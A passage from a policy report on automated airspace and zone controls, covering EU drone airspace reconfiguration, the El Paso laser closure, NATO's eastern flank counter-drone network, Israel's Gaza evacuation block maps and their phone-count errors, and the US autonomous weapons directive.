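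6. The change expires, or a person reviews it. Software can run the clock. If nobody sets an end time, a temporary zone may last for years.

If the guards' map updates at once but the road signs take 90 seconds, drivers can unknowingly break the new rule during that time. The power to search should therefore begin only after the notice has gone out.

### How the EU clears drones out of the way

Civil aviation has written rules for most of these steps. U-space is the European Union's system for managing large numbers of drones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires drones to have the support of certified service providers when they fly in airspace that a member state has designated as U-space. These providers identify each drone over a network, inform its operator of restrictions, authorise each flight and report nearby traffic.

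The regulation defines "dynamic airspace reconfiguration" as a temporary change to the limits of this airspace to make room for manned aircraft. A companion law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/665* (2021), makes air traffic control units responsible for these changes where U-space lies inside controlled airspace. The unit shrinks the area open to drones by moving the area's sides or ceiling, and notifies the service providers. The law does not specify whether a controller must make each change personally.

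EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-ATS* (2022), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, advises air traffic control units to change the boundaries of drone airspace only when manned and unmanned aircraft might collide. It suggests three stages: lowering the ceiling so that drones can keep flying beneath the manned aircraft, closing one section down to the ground, or closing the whole area.

Suppose a rescue helicopter has to land at a hospital inside a U-space area. The controller lowers the drones' ceiling from 120 to 45 metres along the helicopter's route and closes the section around the hospital. The message then passes through several hands:

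- The control unit notifies the service providers.
- The providers check every authorised flight against the new limits, which the regulation requires them to do continuously, and update or withdraw authorisations.
- Each operator follows the revised authorisation or flies to a safe landing point chosen before take-off.

EASA's guidance refers to an industry standard that suggests warning drone operators at least two minutes before a restriction starts, or earlier if the drone needs longer to leave. A drone 1.8 kilometres inside a section about to close needs two minutes to get out at 15 metres a second, or three if a headwind slows it to 10. Software that ignored the wind would send the warning a minute late, and the drone might still be there when a helicopter arrived.

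Checking drone flights against a new airspace boundary is a good task for automation. The service providers can do this for hundreds of flights faster than a controller can, and nothing in the regulation's article on flight authorisations requires a person to approve each withdrawal. It makes sense for the software to close too much airspace rather than too little, because missing a needed closure could bring down a helicopter, which is far worse than the parcel delay that a mistaken closure usually causes. But forced landings can also hurt people on the ground, so the guidance is for control units to let flights finish where possible.

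A reconfiguration may have a published end time, but without one it applies until further notice. That can waste airspace, but reopening it automatically would be dangerous if the helicopter were still at the hospital. A timer is safe only when it restores the safer rule, so here the software should wait for confirmation that the helicopter has left.

### Drones that do not listen

U-space depends on operators cooperating. An intruder does not request authorisation, so there is none to withdraw. Some legal drones are also outside the system, because the regulation exempts model aircraft clubs and some very light drones. A drone without an authorisation is therefore not necessarily hostile.

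Dynamic reconfiguration is also meant for managing traffic rather than security. A government that wants to close airspace around a summit has to use a separate restriction, which the service providers then pass on to operators in the same way. The regulation does not cover military and state flights, but according to one of its recitals, member states should be able to restrict U-space to make room for them.

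In September 2025, Denmark changed its airspace access rules and gained sensors at the same time. It closed its airspace to civilian drones for several days after a surge of drone sightings over airports and military sites. According to Defense-Aerospace's *NATO Moves to Field Counter-Drone Systems Within Months to Oppose Russian Airspace*, Sweden sent radar and counter-drone units to help protect European meetings in Copenhagen, and Germany stationed an air defence frigate in the harbour.

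A ban on drone flights makes intruders easier to find. Suppose 200 harmless drones and one hostile drone are normally in the air, and the ban grounds all the harmless ones except five whose owners have not heard about it. The chance that any given drone is hostile rises from 1 in 201 to 1 in 6. That justifies a closer look at each drone, but a force that shot down everything still flying would hit five harmless drones for every hostile one.

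### Three agencies and a laser at El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, but lifted it within hours. By then, airlines had cancelled 14 flights and medical evacuation flights had taken other routes, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The mayor learned of the closure only after the alert went out.

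The government said that drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels had crossed the border. But unnamed sources told the Tribune that the FAA had closed the airspace to protect airliners from an anti-drone laser. They said the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use the laser near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, without coordinating with the FAA. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the Pentagon and the FAA had planned to discuss the system on 20 February. In ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026), one source said the laser had brought down a balloon.

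Later events support the sources' account. *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests after earlier deployments closed* (Ding, 2026) reports that on 26 February the military used the laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone that turned out to belong to the border agency. The FAA closed more airspace, this time around Fort Hancock, about 80 kilometres away. In March, the military announced laser tests meant to "specifically address FAA safety concerns".

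The El Paso closure went wrong at most of the six steps. A friendly weapon triggered it, the check apparently failed to recognise a balloon, the boundary took in a whole airport, and local officials had no warning. The ten-day limit was unrelated to how long the danger lasted. Cartel drones would have been a poor trigger in any case. A homeland security official told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones near the southern border in six months. That is about six an hour, so a program that closed airspace at every detection would keep it closed almost all the time.

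The published accounts attribute the dispute to officials rather than software. Automation could have sped up the same dispute without improving the outcome. If the border agency's program had fired at the balloon and the FAA's program had closed the airspace in response, both would have worked as designed, and the patients' flights would still have had to divert.

The agencies responded by agreeing on limits in advance. In April, the FAA (2026) announced that a joint assessment had found no undue risk to passenger aircraft if proper controls were in place. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the agreement allows pre-approved use of counter-drone tools under defined conditions, which should reduce the need for emergency closures.

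The agreement deals with the danger to airliners, but a laser that is safe for airliners can still hit one of the border agency's own drones. To prevent that, the military needs to know which drones the agency is flying. In June, Congressman Gabe Vasquez was still asking for a report on how the military coordinates with the Department of Homeland Security, the border agency's parent department, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026).

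### NATO's unmanned belt

The agencies that failed to coordinate at El Paso belonged to one government, whereas NATO wants to link the sensors and weapons of many governments along its border with Russia and Belarus. General Chris Donahue, who commands the US Army in Europe and Africa, announced the idea in July 2025 as the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, according to Army Times (2025). It has since become the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, a better name because the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, describes it as a distributed system and not a geographic line or a set of fixed positions.

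The plan includes a belt in which NATO would rely on machines at the start of a war. In *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (Ruitenberg, 2026), Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's Allied Land Command described it as a zone where machines are put at risk instead of soldiers. A "data backbone" would connect thousands of sensors, including microphones and cameras, with effectors such as counter-drone weapons. *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises leaked documents that describe a network from Finland to Romania in which another node takes over if one fails.

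The belt would not have a fixed edge. According to the Alliance's description, it can be "expanded to the east ahead of crisis as authorities change". This could mean moving machines up to the border from further back, or across it. Either would change the Alliance's posture as well as the boundary, so political leaders should make the decision, as they should when fighters move close to a rival's border.

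Thousands of sensors also produce many false alarms. If 5,000 sensors each raised one false alarm a week, the network would receive about 30 an hour. Requiring confirmation from a different type of sensor would remove many of these, though a balloon can fool both a camera and a radar. Software could then direct more sensors to the remaining tracks and suggest where to send mobile teams. In May 2026, Latvia was already planning to send teams with interceptor drones to its border after a series of incursions (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border in wake of drone*).

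Much of this is still in development. NATO tested parts of it in Lithuania and Finland in late 2025, and in October 2026 it ran two weeks of trials in Latvia that connected sensors, command systems and effectors from different suppliers. The initiative aims for an initial counter-drone capability in 2027, according to *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026). Latvia is one of eight countries in the first group, but *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026) notes that NATO's briefing gave no dates for individual Latvian sites. An initial capability may therefore cover only small parts of the roughly 3,500-kilometre border.

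### Who has the final say?

TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* reports that human operators will have the final say on whether a drone can strike. Major Ben Schiff, the American officer who is product manager for the data backbone, said that people decide what a drone does but don't need to fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots".

Gent described a larger role for the machines, saying that sensors should be able to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". This is compatible with people having the "final say" if they approve strikes on ground targets while machines may fire at drones, or if "final say" can mean a power to veto. Governments joining the network need to know which of these arrangements they are accepting.

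Even individual approval could become a formality. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, the time from detection to strike on the eastern flank can be as little as three to five minutes. An operator who had to decide on ten simultaneous alerts within three minutes would have 18 seconds for each.

Gent also pointed out that NATO members give autonomous sensors different permissions to fire effectors, a problem that better software cannot solve. The issue already arises in peacetime, when a government has to decide whether to shoot down a stray drone and consider where it might land. Major General Christopher Norrie of the US Army wants "one kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*), but joining one network does not give members the same rules.

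### One drone and two countries

One cautious solution is to apply the strictest permission whenever an action affects more than one country. Suppose Country A lets the network fire automatically at unidentified drones in a closed border strip, while Country B requires one of its officers to approve every shot. A sensor in Country A detects a drone 6 kilometres from the border, flying towards Country B at 50 metres a second, so it will cross in two minutes.

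The rules should change some distance before the border, because a damaged drone can keep flying. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) includes a photograph from the Latvian trials of a target drone in a long, descending glide after an interceptor hit it. If a damaged drone could glide up to 2.5 kilometres, one hit close to the border could land on a house in Country B.

| Position of the drone | Time there | Countries affected | What the network may do |
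|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 2.5 km before the border | 70 seconds | A | Fire automatically |
| Last 2.5 km before the border | 50 seconds | A and B | Fire if B's officer approves |
| Inside Country B | Until it leaves or lands | B, and A if it supplies the interceptor | Fire if B's officer approves |

Suppose Country A's first interceptor misses a drone, and a town in Country B lies 4 kilometres past the border. To keep the wreck from reaching the town, the next interceptor must hit the drone within 30 seconds of its crossing, before it flies more than 1.5 kilometres past the border. The officer needs 40 seconds to check the track and approve the shot, and the interceptor then needs 20 seconds to reach the drone.

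If the network requests approval only when the drone crosses the border, it has 30 seconds for a 60-second task. If it requests approval when the drone is 2.5 kilometres from the border, it has 80 seconds. If it shares the track with Country B as soon as the sensor detects the drone, it has two and a half minutes. The strict permission can therefore work if the network warns Country B far enough in advance. Sharing the track uses no force, so the countries could let the network do it automatically.

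The result would change if Country B were stricter and allowed only tracking in peacetime. The network could follow the drone and warn the town, but could not fire once the wreckage might land there. The drone might hit a power station that an interceptor could have saved. Supporters of a more permissive rule could fairly object that one cautious government weakens the defence of the others, since the drone may fly on into a third country.

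But if the most permissive country decided, its government would be accepting risks on behalf of residents of other countries, who cannot vote it out. Governments would do better to agree, before an incursion, on common permissions for particular strips and types of drone. For civil drones, the EU already requires member states to decide jointly on any U-space that crosses a border.

The software also needs the current permissions. If Country B withdraws its consent at 2 p.m., a network still using a table from noon will apply a rule that no longer exists. U-space providers must send out airspace information with the time of the update and a version number or period of validity. A military network could label permissions the same way and limit itself to tracking once they expire.

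### Separate switches for surveillance, access and force

Raising an alert level often changes several things at once. Going from "yellow" to "red" might turn on more cameras, close a road and let weapons fire with fewer checks. If software is allowed to raise the level to get a better view of an unknown drone, it also gains permission to shoot at the drone before the cameras have shown what it is.

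Each kind of change should therefore have its own switch, and software should control only some of them.

| Change | May software make it within pre-set limits? | Likely cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Point more sensors at an area | Yes, for a limited time | Lost privacy and less cover elsewhere |
| Close a small area to drones | Yes, with notice and time to land | Delayed flights or a forced landing |
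| Close an airport | No | Stranded travellers and delayed patients |
| Extend an area where guards may search people | No, where the law gives officials discretion | Searches of people who have done nothing |
| Stop weapons from firing | Yes | A real threat may get through |
| Let weapons fire with fewer checks or at more types of target | No | Deaths that nobody can reverse |

Tighter access can cause harm, as the medical flights at El Paso show. Exceptions and limits on the size and duration of a closure reduce this risk. Under EASA's guidance, control units should give priority to special operations, including medical flights, when they reconfigure airspace.

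The last two rows of the table are opposites and need different treatment. Software that detects an airliner entering the area should be able to immediately stop weapons from firing. When the airliner leaves, the software should restore only the permission that a person had already given. Allowing anything more should require a new decision by the commander.

### People inside the zone

A person does not become a lawful target by being in a closed zone, though their presence there may be suspicious. Under the rule of distinction, whether someone may be attacked depends on their status and conduct, not their location. If there is doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat the person as a civilian. Civilians also keep their protection if they ignore orders to leave, such as those Israel has issued in Gaza.

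The word "unmanned" could obscure the presence of civilians in NATO's belt, because it describes the equipment NATO plans to use there, not the population. Suppose a government orders 2,000 residents out of the belt and 95 percent of them leave. The other 100 are ill, are looking after animals, or never received the message. If 20 enemy scouts then enter, a sensor that detects movement will find 120 people, and five out of six will be civilians. Under a rule that allowed fire at anyone inside, most of the people killed would be residents.

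A Latvian commander told Ruitenberg that no vehicles move in the "gray zone" in Ukraine because "any movement is destroyed". The commander was describing the danger of a modern front line, but a rule to destroy anything that moves would be unlawful. A vehicle in the belt might be an ambulance, and objects, like people, are lawful targets only if they meet their own legal test. The network would therefore have to identify each vehicle as well as locate it. The ICRC's proposed limits would bar autonomous weapons in the belt from targeting people.

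Location can still be useful evidence. But a man carrying a rocket launcher towards a sensor mast inside the closed belt deserves more attention than a man with a fishing rod there, because of what he is carrying and doing. In peacetime, a border guard who finds either man is policing, so the stricter police rules on force apply.

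## Evacuation blocks in Gaza

Before an army attacks anything in an area, it has to consider how many civilians are there. The Israeli military has used software to estimate that number in Gaza since October 2023, the first month of its war with Hamas.

On 13 October 2023, six days after Hamas-led groups attacked Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Later orders covered smaller areas. On 1 December, the IDF (2023) published a map that divided the territory into numbered blocks, so that orders could tell people which blocks to leave. The map divides 364 square kilometres into 623 blocks, which average about 0.6 square kilometres each. The IDF uses much the same division to estimate how many people remain.

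### From phones to colours

Newser's *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza* (2023) describes a live map of northern Gaza that The New York Times saw that October. Neighbourhoods were white or red if most residents were still there, and turned yellow and green as the majority left. Human Rights Watch assessed the tool in 2024 and reports that it combined cell tower data with other surveillance and tracked more than one million phones. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, or about one for every two residents.

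By December, the map's colours had a different meaning. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes a control room in Beersheba where green marked places that up to 75 percent of residents had fled, and blue marked places in the south that held up to three times their normal population. Data analysts, lawyers and translators worked there with an officer who had phone numbers for tank commanders and tens of thousands of civilians. According to this account, the map was a decision aid, because people in the room chose what to tell residents.

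Green is a risky colour because it usually means "go". If 75 percent of a block's 4,000 residents have fled, 1,000 are still there. A number on the screen would be harder to misread.

Little is known about how commanders used the colours. An Israeli general told the Times that the map "tells you how many civilians are in the area", so a brigade commander can see whether tanks or infantry can go in. According to Human Rights Watch, officers also told journalists that the data informed the choice of weapons in a given place. No published rule links a colour to what forces were permitted to do, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tool.

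### When a blackout looks like an evacuation

Suppose 1,000 people remain in a block and 60 percent of them carry a working phone. A simple count of phones shows 600. If a blackout cuts off half of those phones, the count falls to 300, although nobody has left.

A program can correct for people without phones by dividing the count by 0.6, so a count of 600 gives an estimate of 1,000. This works only while the share of people counted stays at 60 percent. After the blackout, a count of 300 gives an estimate of 500, although 1,000 people are still in the block. If the rules barred heavy artillery fire into any block with more than 500 people, the artillery could now fire into this one.

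Software could probably recognise a general blackout. Very few people could leave Gaza, so phones that disappear from one block should reappear in another. If the total for the whole territory drops from a million to half a million overnight, the network has failed, and the software can double every count. A local failure is much harder to spot, because a damaged tower that cuts off 300 phones lowers the total by only 0.03 percent, which looks like normal variation.

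The people who stay may also own fewer phones than those who leave. Suppose the block's 4,000 residents had 2,400 phones between them, and the 3,000 who left took 2,250. The remaining 1,000 people, many of them old or ill, would have 150 phones. The corrected estimate would be 250 people, a quarter of the true figure, even if the network worked perfectly.

An outdated population baseline adds another error. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data for each block included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, people's movements, the number of attacks and the surnames of the largest families. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, but the data resembled descriptions of the evacuation map. If a census recorded 3,000 people in a block that has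 since grown to 4,000, a program that subtracts 3,000 departures from the census figure will show the block as empty when 1,000 people are still there.

The military also sends evacuation warnings over the phone network. When the network fails, residents stop receiving them and drop out of the count as if they had left. A near-total blackout hit Gaza on the evening of 4 December 2023, while Israeli forces were bombing Khan Younis. Limited service returned the next day, but few residents had electricity to charge their phones.

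### Which block is the phone in?

Even a working phone may appear in the wrong block. Cell tower triangulation estimates a phone's position from the towers it can reach, and Human Rights Watch considers this method unlikely to show someone's precise location. Damage to the network makes the estimate less accurate, because a phone that loses its nearest tower may connect to one further away.

The blocks are small compared with plausible errors in phone location. If the average block were a square, each side would be about 760 metres long. With an error of 300 metres, a phone would be certain to appear in the right block only if it were in a central square about 160 metres wide, which is less than 5 percent of the block's area.

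These mistakes roughly cancel out if two neighbouring blocks have similar populations, but not if one is nearly empty and the other is full of displaced people, which is common after an evacuation order. Phones from the full block can make the nearly empty one look inhabited, which may only delay an attack. But if 100 people are sheltering near the edge of the nearly empty block, their phones may appear to be in the full one.

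Even a correct total would not show where people are within the block. Suppose a strike endangers 2 percent of a block's area. If 1,000 people were spread evenly across the block, about 20 would be in danger. If 400 of them were sheltering in a school next to the target, all 400 could be. The block would be the same colour on the map in both cases, although the map in Beersheba also had labels for hospitals, mosques and shelters, which would help a careful user.

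### Seventy-four orders in seven months

The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research organisation, logged every order that the IDF's Arabic-language spokesman, Avichay Adraee, posted on X from 1 January to 31 July 2025. CIR's *Analysis of Forced Displacement Through Evacuation Orders in Gaza* (2025) counts 74 displacement orders. In 61 of them, Adraee told people to leave an area, and in 13 he announced a buffer zone that civilians must not enter. The orders covered 500 of the 623 blocks, and 478 blocks appeared in more than one order. Two blocks in Jabalia, in northern Gaza, appeared in 11 orders.

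CIR mapped the areas that the military had highlighted and counted a whole block even when an order highlighted only half of it, which may slightly overstate the area. Some orders named a block in the text that the map did not highlight. In others, the highlighting cut across block boundaries, and a family in the unmarked half of a block had to guess whether the order applied to them. Simple software could have prevented some of this confusion by blocking any order whose text and map disagreed.

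Over the same seven months, the buffer zone grew from 32 to 76 percent of Gaza's land, although it had shrunk during a ceasefire early in the year. The humanitarian zone at al-Mawasi, where the military had told people to go, shrank from 74 to 24 square kilometres.

CIR also verified 215 violent incidents, of which 21 happened in evacuated areas within five days of an order and 20 in places where the orders had sent people. These figures show that following an order did not guarantee safety, but they cannot be used to compare the risk of leaving with the risk of staying, because the record of incidents is incomplete and nobody knows how many people were in each area.

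Orders could also contradict each other within a day. According to The Washington Post, leaflets dropped on eastern Khan Younis on a Monday in December 2023 told people to flee to Rafah, and new ones on Tuesday told them to stay inside shelters and schools. Human Rights Watch's *Screenshot of two evacuation orders shared on X/Twitter* documents a similar case from July 2024, when the military directed residents to western Gaza City and, less than 24 hours later, told people there to leave. A resident who had the first message but not the second would have gone to the wrong place. Issue and expiry times on each order, as in the EU's drone airspace notices, would at least have shown which one was current.

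### The yellow line

Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew to a new boundary, the "yellow line", which the agreement treated as temporary until they withdrew further. The IDF (2025) began marking it that month with concrete barriers and yellow poles 3.5 metres high, about 200 metres apart.

The line has moved, and residents have often been unable to tell where it runs. The Times of Israel's *New maps provided to aid groups show expanded zone of IDF control* reports that in 2026 Israel widened the area where its forces might operate, without marking the change on the ground. In July, residents and Hamas officials named at least five places where troops had moved the markers forward, according to Reuters' *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (2026). One man in Gaza City said his family was leaving a shelter for the seventh or eighth time.

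The military then received orders to stop expanding the area, according to Israel National News' *The new directive IDF troops in Gaza received* (August 2026). But on 18 November, tanks crossed the line in central Gaza. Some residents called it the first such advance since the ceasefire, according to *Israel launches ground operation in central Gaza, dozens flee* (al-Mughrabi and Issa, 2026). By then, Israel controlled about two-thirds of Gaza, according to *Israeli military begins a new thrust in Gaza, witnesses say* (al-Mughrabi, 2026). Around the start of December, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF fortifies Gaza's Yellow Line with new defensive barrier* reported that the military had completed a trench and embankment along the southern part of the line.

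People near the line may face lethal force. The Associated Press' *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division* (2026) reports that nobody has precisely defined the line and that Israeli forces have killed children and other civilians who seemed unaware of it. The military says it fires on people it believes to be militants threatening its troops, but some soldiers described orders to kill anyone who crossed the line. One soldier recalled the instruction "eliminate him no matter what" in interview notes from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group, seen by the Associated Press (2026).

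There is little public evidence of automation at the line. The military told the Associated Press that it had developed a "security zone" there with "intelligence and technological assets", which could mean anything from cameras to software that identifies people. The published accounts attribute the line's movements and the shootings to people, and do not show software choosing where the line runs or when to fire. If someone connected sensors to weapons under the rule those soldiers described, the system would be unlawful even if every sensor worked perfectly, because crossing a line does not make a civilian a lawful target.

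### Warnings and the people who stay

Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but customary law also requires it to give effective advance warning. The protocol does not define "effective", but a warning that people cannot receive, understand or act on in time can hardly qualify.

By early December 2023, the Israeli military said it had sent about 15 million text messages and 12 million recorded messages and made more than 40,000 personal calls, according to MPR News' *Israel's map and evacuation messages for Gaza are adding to the chaos* (2023). These figures do not measure how many people received the messages and could leave. The online block map required internet access, which most residents rarely had. Some warnings used street and neighbourhood names that local people did not know, although the military told The Washington Post that it had since improved its Arabic.

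The notice for the operation in November 2026 was more specific. La Nación's *Israel cruza la llamada ‘línea amarilla’ en Gaza y ordena evacuar sectores* describes an Arabic message from COGAT, the Israeli defence body that deals with civilian affairs in Gaza. In it, COGAT identified the area near Bureij and Nuseirat, announced the temporary closure of part of the main road, and said that a hospital and the neighbouring refugee camps lay outside the operation. But the warning was effective only if enough residents saw it before the tanks arrived.

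One Israeli message in 2023 ended with "He who has warned is not at fault". This is legally wrong, because a warning fulfils only one of the attacker's duties. The attacker must still consider civilians who stay in a block when taking every other precaution and judging proportionality. These civilians also remain protected from attack, because staying at home is not taking a direct part in hostilities.

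Many people also have no real choice about whether to stay. One man who spoke to The Washington Post had to move 24 relatives and his mother, who needed oxygen cylinders to survive. A program that treated everyone still in the block after the deadline as a suspected fighter would flag families like his.

### When is an evacuation lawful?

An order to leave can protect people, and IHL does not prohibit every evacuation. Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, to which Israel is a party, bans forcible transfers of people in occupied territory but lets the occupying power evacuate an area on certain conditions:

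- The security of the population or imperative military reasons must demand it.
- People must stay within the occupied territory unless this is materially impossible.
- As far as practicable, the occupier must provide proper accommodation and satisfactory hygiene, health, safety and nutrition, and keep families together.
- The occupier must bring people back to their homes as soon as hostilities in the area have ceased.

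Israel has maintained since it withdrew its settlers and troops in 2005 that it does not occupy Gaza, in which case Article 49 would not apply. This argument is weakest for the land Israeli troops have held since the ceasefire. The ICRC's study of customary law lists similar limits on displacement, and a right to return, for conflicts with non-state groups, so the main constraints apply whether or not Israel occupies Gaza.

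A phone map cannot show that these conditions are met. It could help with one of them by showing which blocks are already crowded, since a block that holds three times its normal population is a poor place to send more people. In December 2023, Israeli orders sent people to Rafah even though shelters there were far over capacity, as the head of the UN refugee agency in Gaza said at the time.

The condition about return in effect makes the evacuation temporary. There is evidence that Israel does not intend to observe it everywhere. CIR found that at least 88 percent of the areas evacuated in the first seven months of 2025 later became part of the buffer zone. *Thousands of Palestinians Flee Israel's New Assault Past Gaza's "Yellow Line"* (Prager, 2026) reports that Defence Minister Israel Katz proposed in November 2026 that Israel keep areas of Gaza as permanent security zones. Israel says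 it needs the barrier to prevent infiltration and protect its troops and nearby communities. That could justify keeping people away while fighting continues, but a permanent zone is hard to reconcile with a duty to bring them home.

### Does the map protect civilians?

The Israeli military presents the system as proof that it takes precautions. An official told The Washington Post that evacuations had saved lives, and the IDF said it had done more than other Western armies to direct civilians to safer places. As with Fire Factory, the Israeli program that plans air raids, officials say that people make the decisions with information from the software.

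Human Rights Watch argues that the evacuation map and three targeting tools use faulty data and rough approximations. Its main concern about the map is that a commander could wrongly conclude that an area holds few or no civilians and attack it. Human Rights Watch also warns of automation bias.

Both sides could be right about the facts they emphasise. People may make every decision and still rely on a number that is 700 too low. But the Israeli position has some merit, because a commander without the map might have only the old census, and one with it might decide to wait after seeing a red block. Without records of how often commanders called off an attack because of the colours and how often they used them to help justify one, it is impossible to tell whether the map has protected civilians overall.

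The military could test the estimates by comparing the counts for a sample of blocks with the drone footage, which the control room had on three screens, and later with what troops found on the ground. Drones cannot see people indoors, so the footage would give only a minimum count. If troops kept finding people in blocks with low counts, commanders would know how much to distrust the map. The IDF has not published such a comparison.

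### Using an estimate without trusting it too far

A high phone count is better evidence that people remain in a block than a low count is that they have left. If 600 phones are active in a block after the deadline to leave, people are almost certainly in or near it. If none are active, everyone may have left, the tower may have failed, or the batteries may be flat. Even without a blackout, a family of six in which each person has a 30 percent chance of carrying a working phone will have no working phone about 12 percent of the time.

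| Phones in the block | Likely explanations | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Still 600 after the deadline | Many people stayed or came back | Delay the attack, warn again and look more closely |
| Down from 600 to 300, with 300 more elsewhere | People are leaving | Allow more time |
| Down from 600 to 300, with no rise elsewhere | A network failure or flat batteries | Discard the new count and keep the old one |
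| None | An empty block, or people without working phones | Assume that civilians may be present and check by other means |

The software could therefore be allowed to put a planned attack on hold when the count exceeds a limit, or send a second warning, without waiting for a person to approve. A mistaken hold may delay the attacker or make it miss a target, and sometimes endanger its own troops, so a commander should be able to lift the hold after examining better evidence. The software should never lift a hold or permit a larger weapon because a count has fallen.

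A phone count and a passed evacuation deadline cannot establish, even together, that a block is empty of civilians, because the people least able to leave are often the least likely to have a working phone.

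## National rules for armed forces

International humanitarian law does not specify how much an army may rely on software, such as programs that count phones in Gaza or schedule strikes. Armed forces partly settle this in internal rules, which bind their own personnel and which a defence ministry can usually change without a parliamentary vote. One of the most detailed public examples is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version.

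To compare national rules, suppose four armed drones are patrolling Sector A, a strip of open country. A sensor detects vehicles in Sector B, 25 kilometres away, and software at headquarters sends the patrol there without human approval. In one version, a crew has to approve every shot. In the other, the drones find and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

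The directive's main rule requires a weapon's design to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the rule does not require manual control. A person could assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate by itself. The rule therefore permits delegation within pre-set limits, even for lethal force.

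Under those limits, a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The controls must also show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. This information was needed by the American officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 without realising that they would fire.

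The directive distinguishes weapons much as the chair of the UN talks did. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

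Air defence systems such as Phalanx can avoid this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, provided the weapons select only objects, not people, as targets. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect drones. The weapon does not have to be at the base it defends, so a network that chooses among launchers at several sites could still be exempt. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

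An "operator-supervised" system must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which a crew with ten seconds to decide may be unable to do. But a programme that claims the exemption skips the review in which senior officials would examine that claim. The directive calls for a written record of why the exemption applies, which would be a better safeguard if it had to include intervention times measured in exercises.

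The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the rule on human judgment. Breaking Defense (2023) reported doubts about whether any programme had ever gone through the review. If none had, either no proposed weapon had needed it or any that did had received a waiver. Congress now requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 and, under the 2026 defence act, written notice within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends the waiver.

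### Software that moves weapons but does not fire them

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover a program that allocates camera drones, tanker aircraft or foot patrols. It is less clear whether it covers planning tools. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions ranking selected targets and timing shots, but only as functions of a weapon. The same calculation could therefore be subject to the directive inside a missile battery but exempt in a separate program at headquarters.

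In the first version of the test case, the crew selects the targets, so the drones need no senior review. It is unclear whether the directive covers the software that moves the drones. The directive's statement of purpose includes autonomous functions in remotely operated armed platforms, which could cover a program built into the drones' controls. A program on a headquarters server that also sends orders to trucks and radar teams looks more like a non-weapon system.

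The second version is easier to classify because the drones attack wherever the software sends them. If the commander meant them to operate only in Sector A, they are not allowed to attack in Sector B without further input from an operator. If the commander approved both sectors, the software can choose between them. The drones would need a new senior review only if the new surroundings were so different, such as a town instead of open country, that the original approval no longer applied.

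The gap is therefore widest where a person still approves each shot. Armed drones could arrive over a village in Sector B, and leave Sector A unwatched, although nobody decided that they should. Nobody has fired, but the villagers are now closer to a possible use of force. Several other rules apply, each with weaknesses:

- Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for unlawful orders and for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This fits poorly when software makes a bad move and nobody intended a crime.
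- Rules of engagement can forbid armed flights over a sector or name the officer who must approve them. They are probably the most useful control, but governments usually keep them secret and can change them overnight.
- A legal review of the drone and its missiles need not include the scheduling program unless that program counts as part of the weapon.
- The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI require well-defined uses and a way to switch systems off. They do not list which moves need a person's approval.

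Congress's 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028. The framework covers more than weapons. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a program that 40 planners use to move every armed drone in a region would not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that it is unclear how far the framework applies to them.

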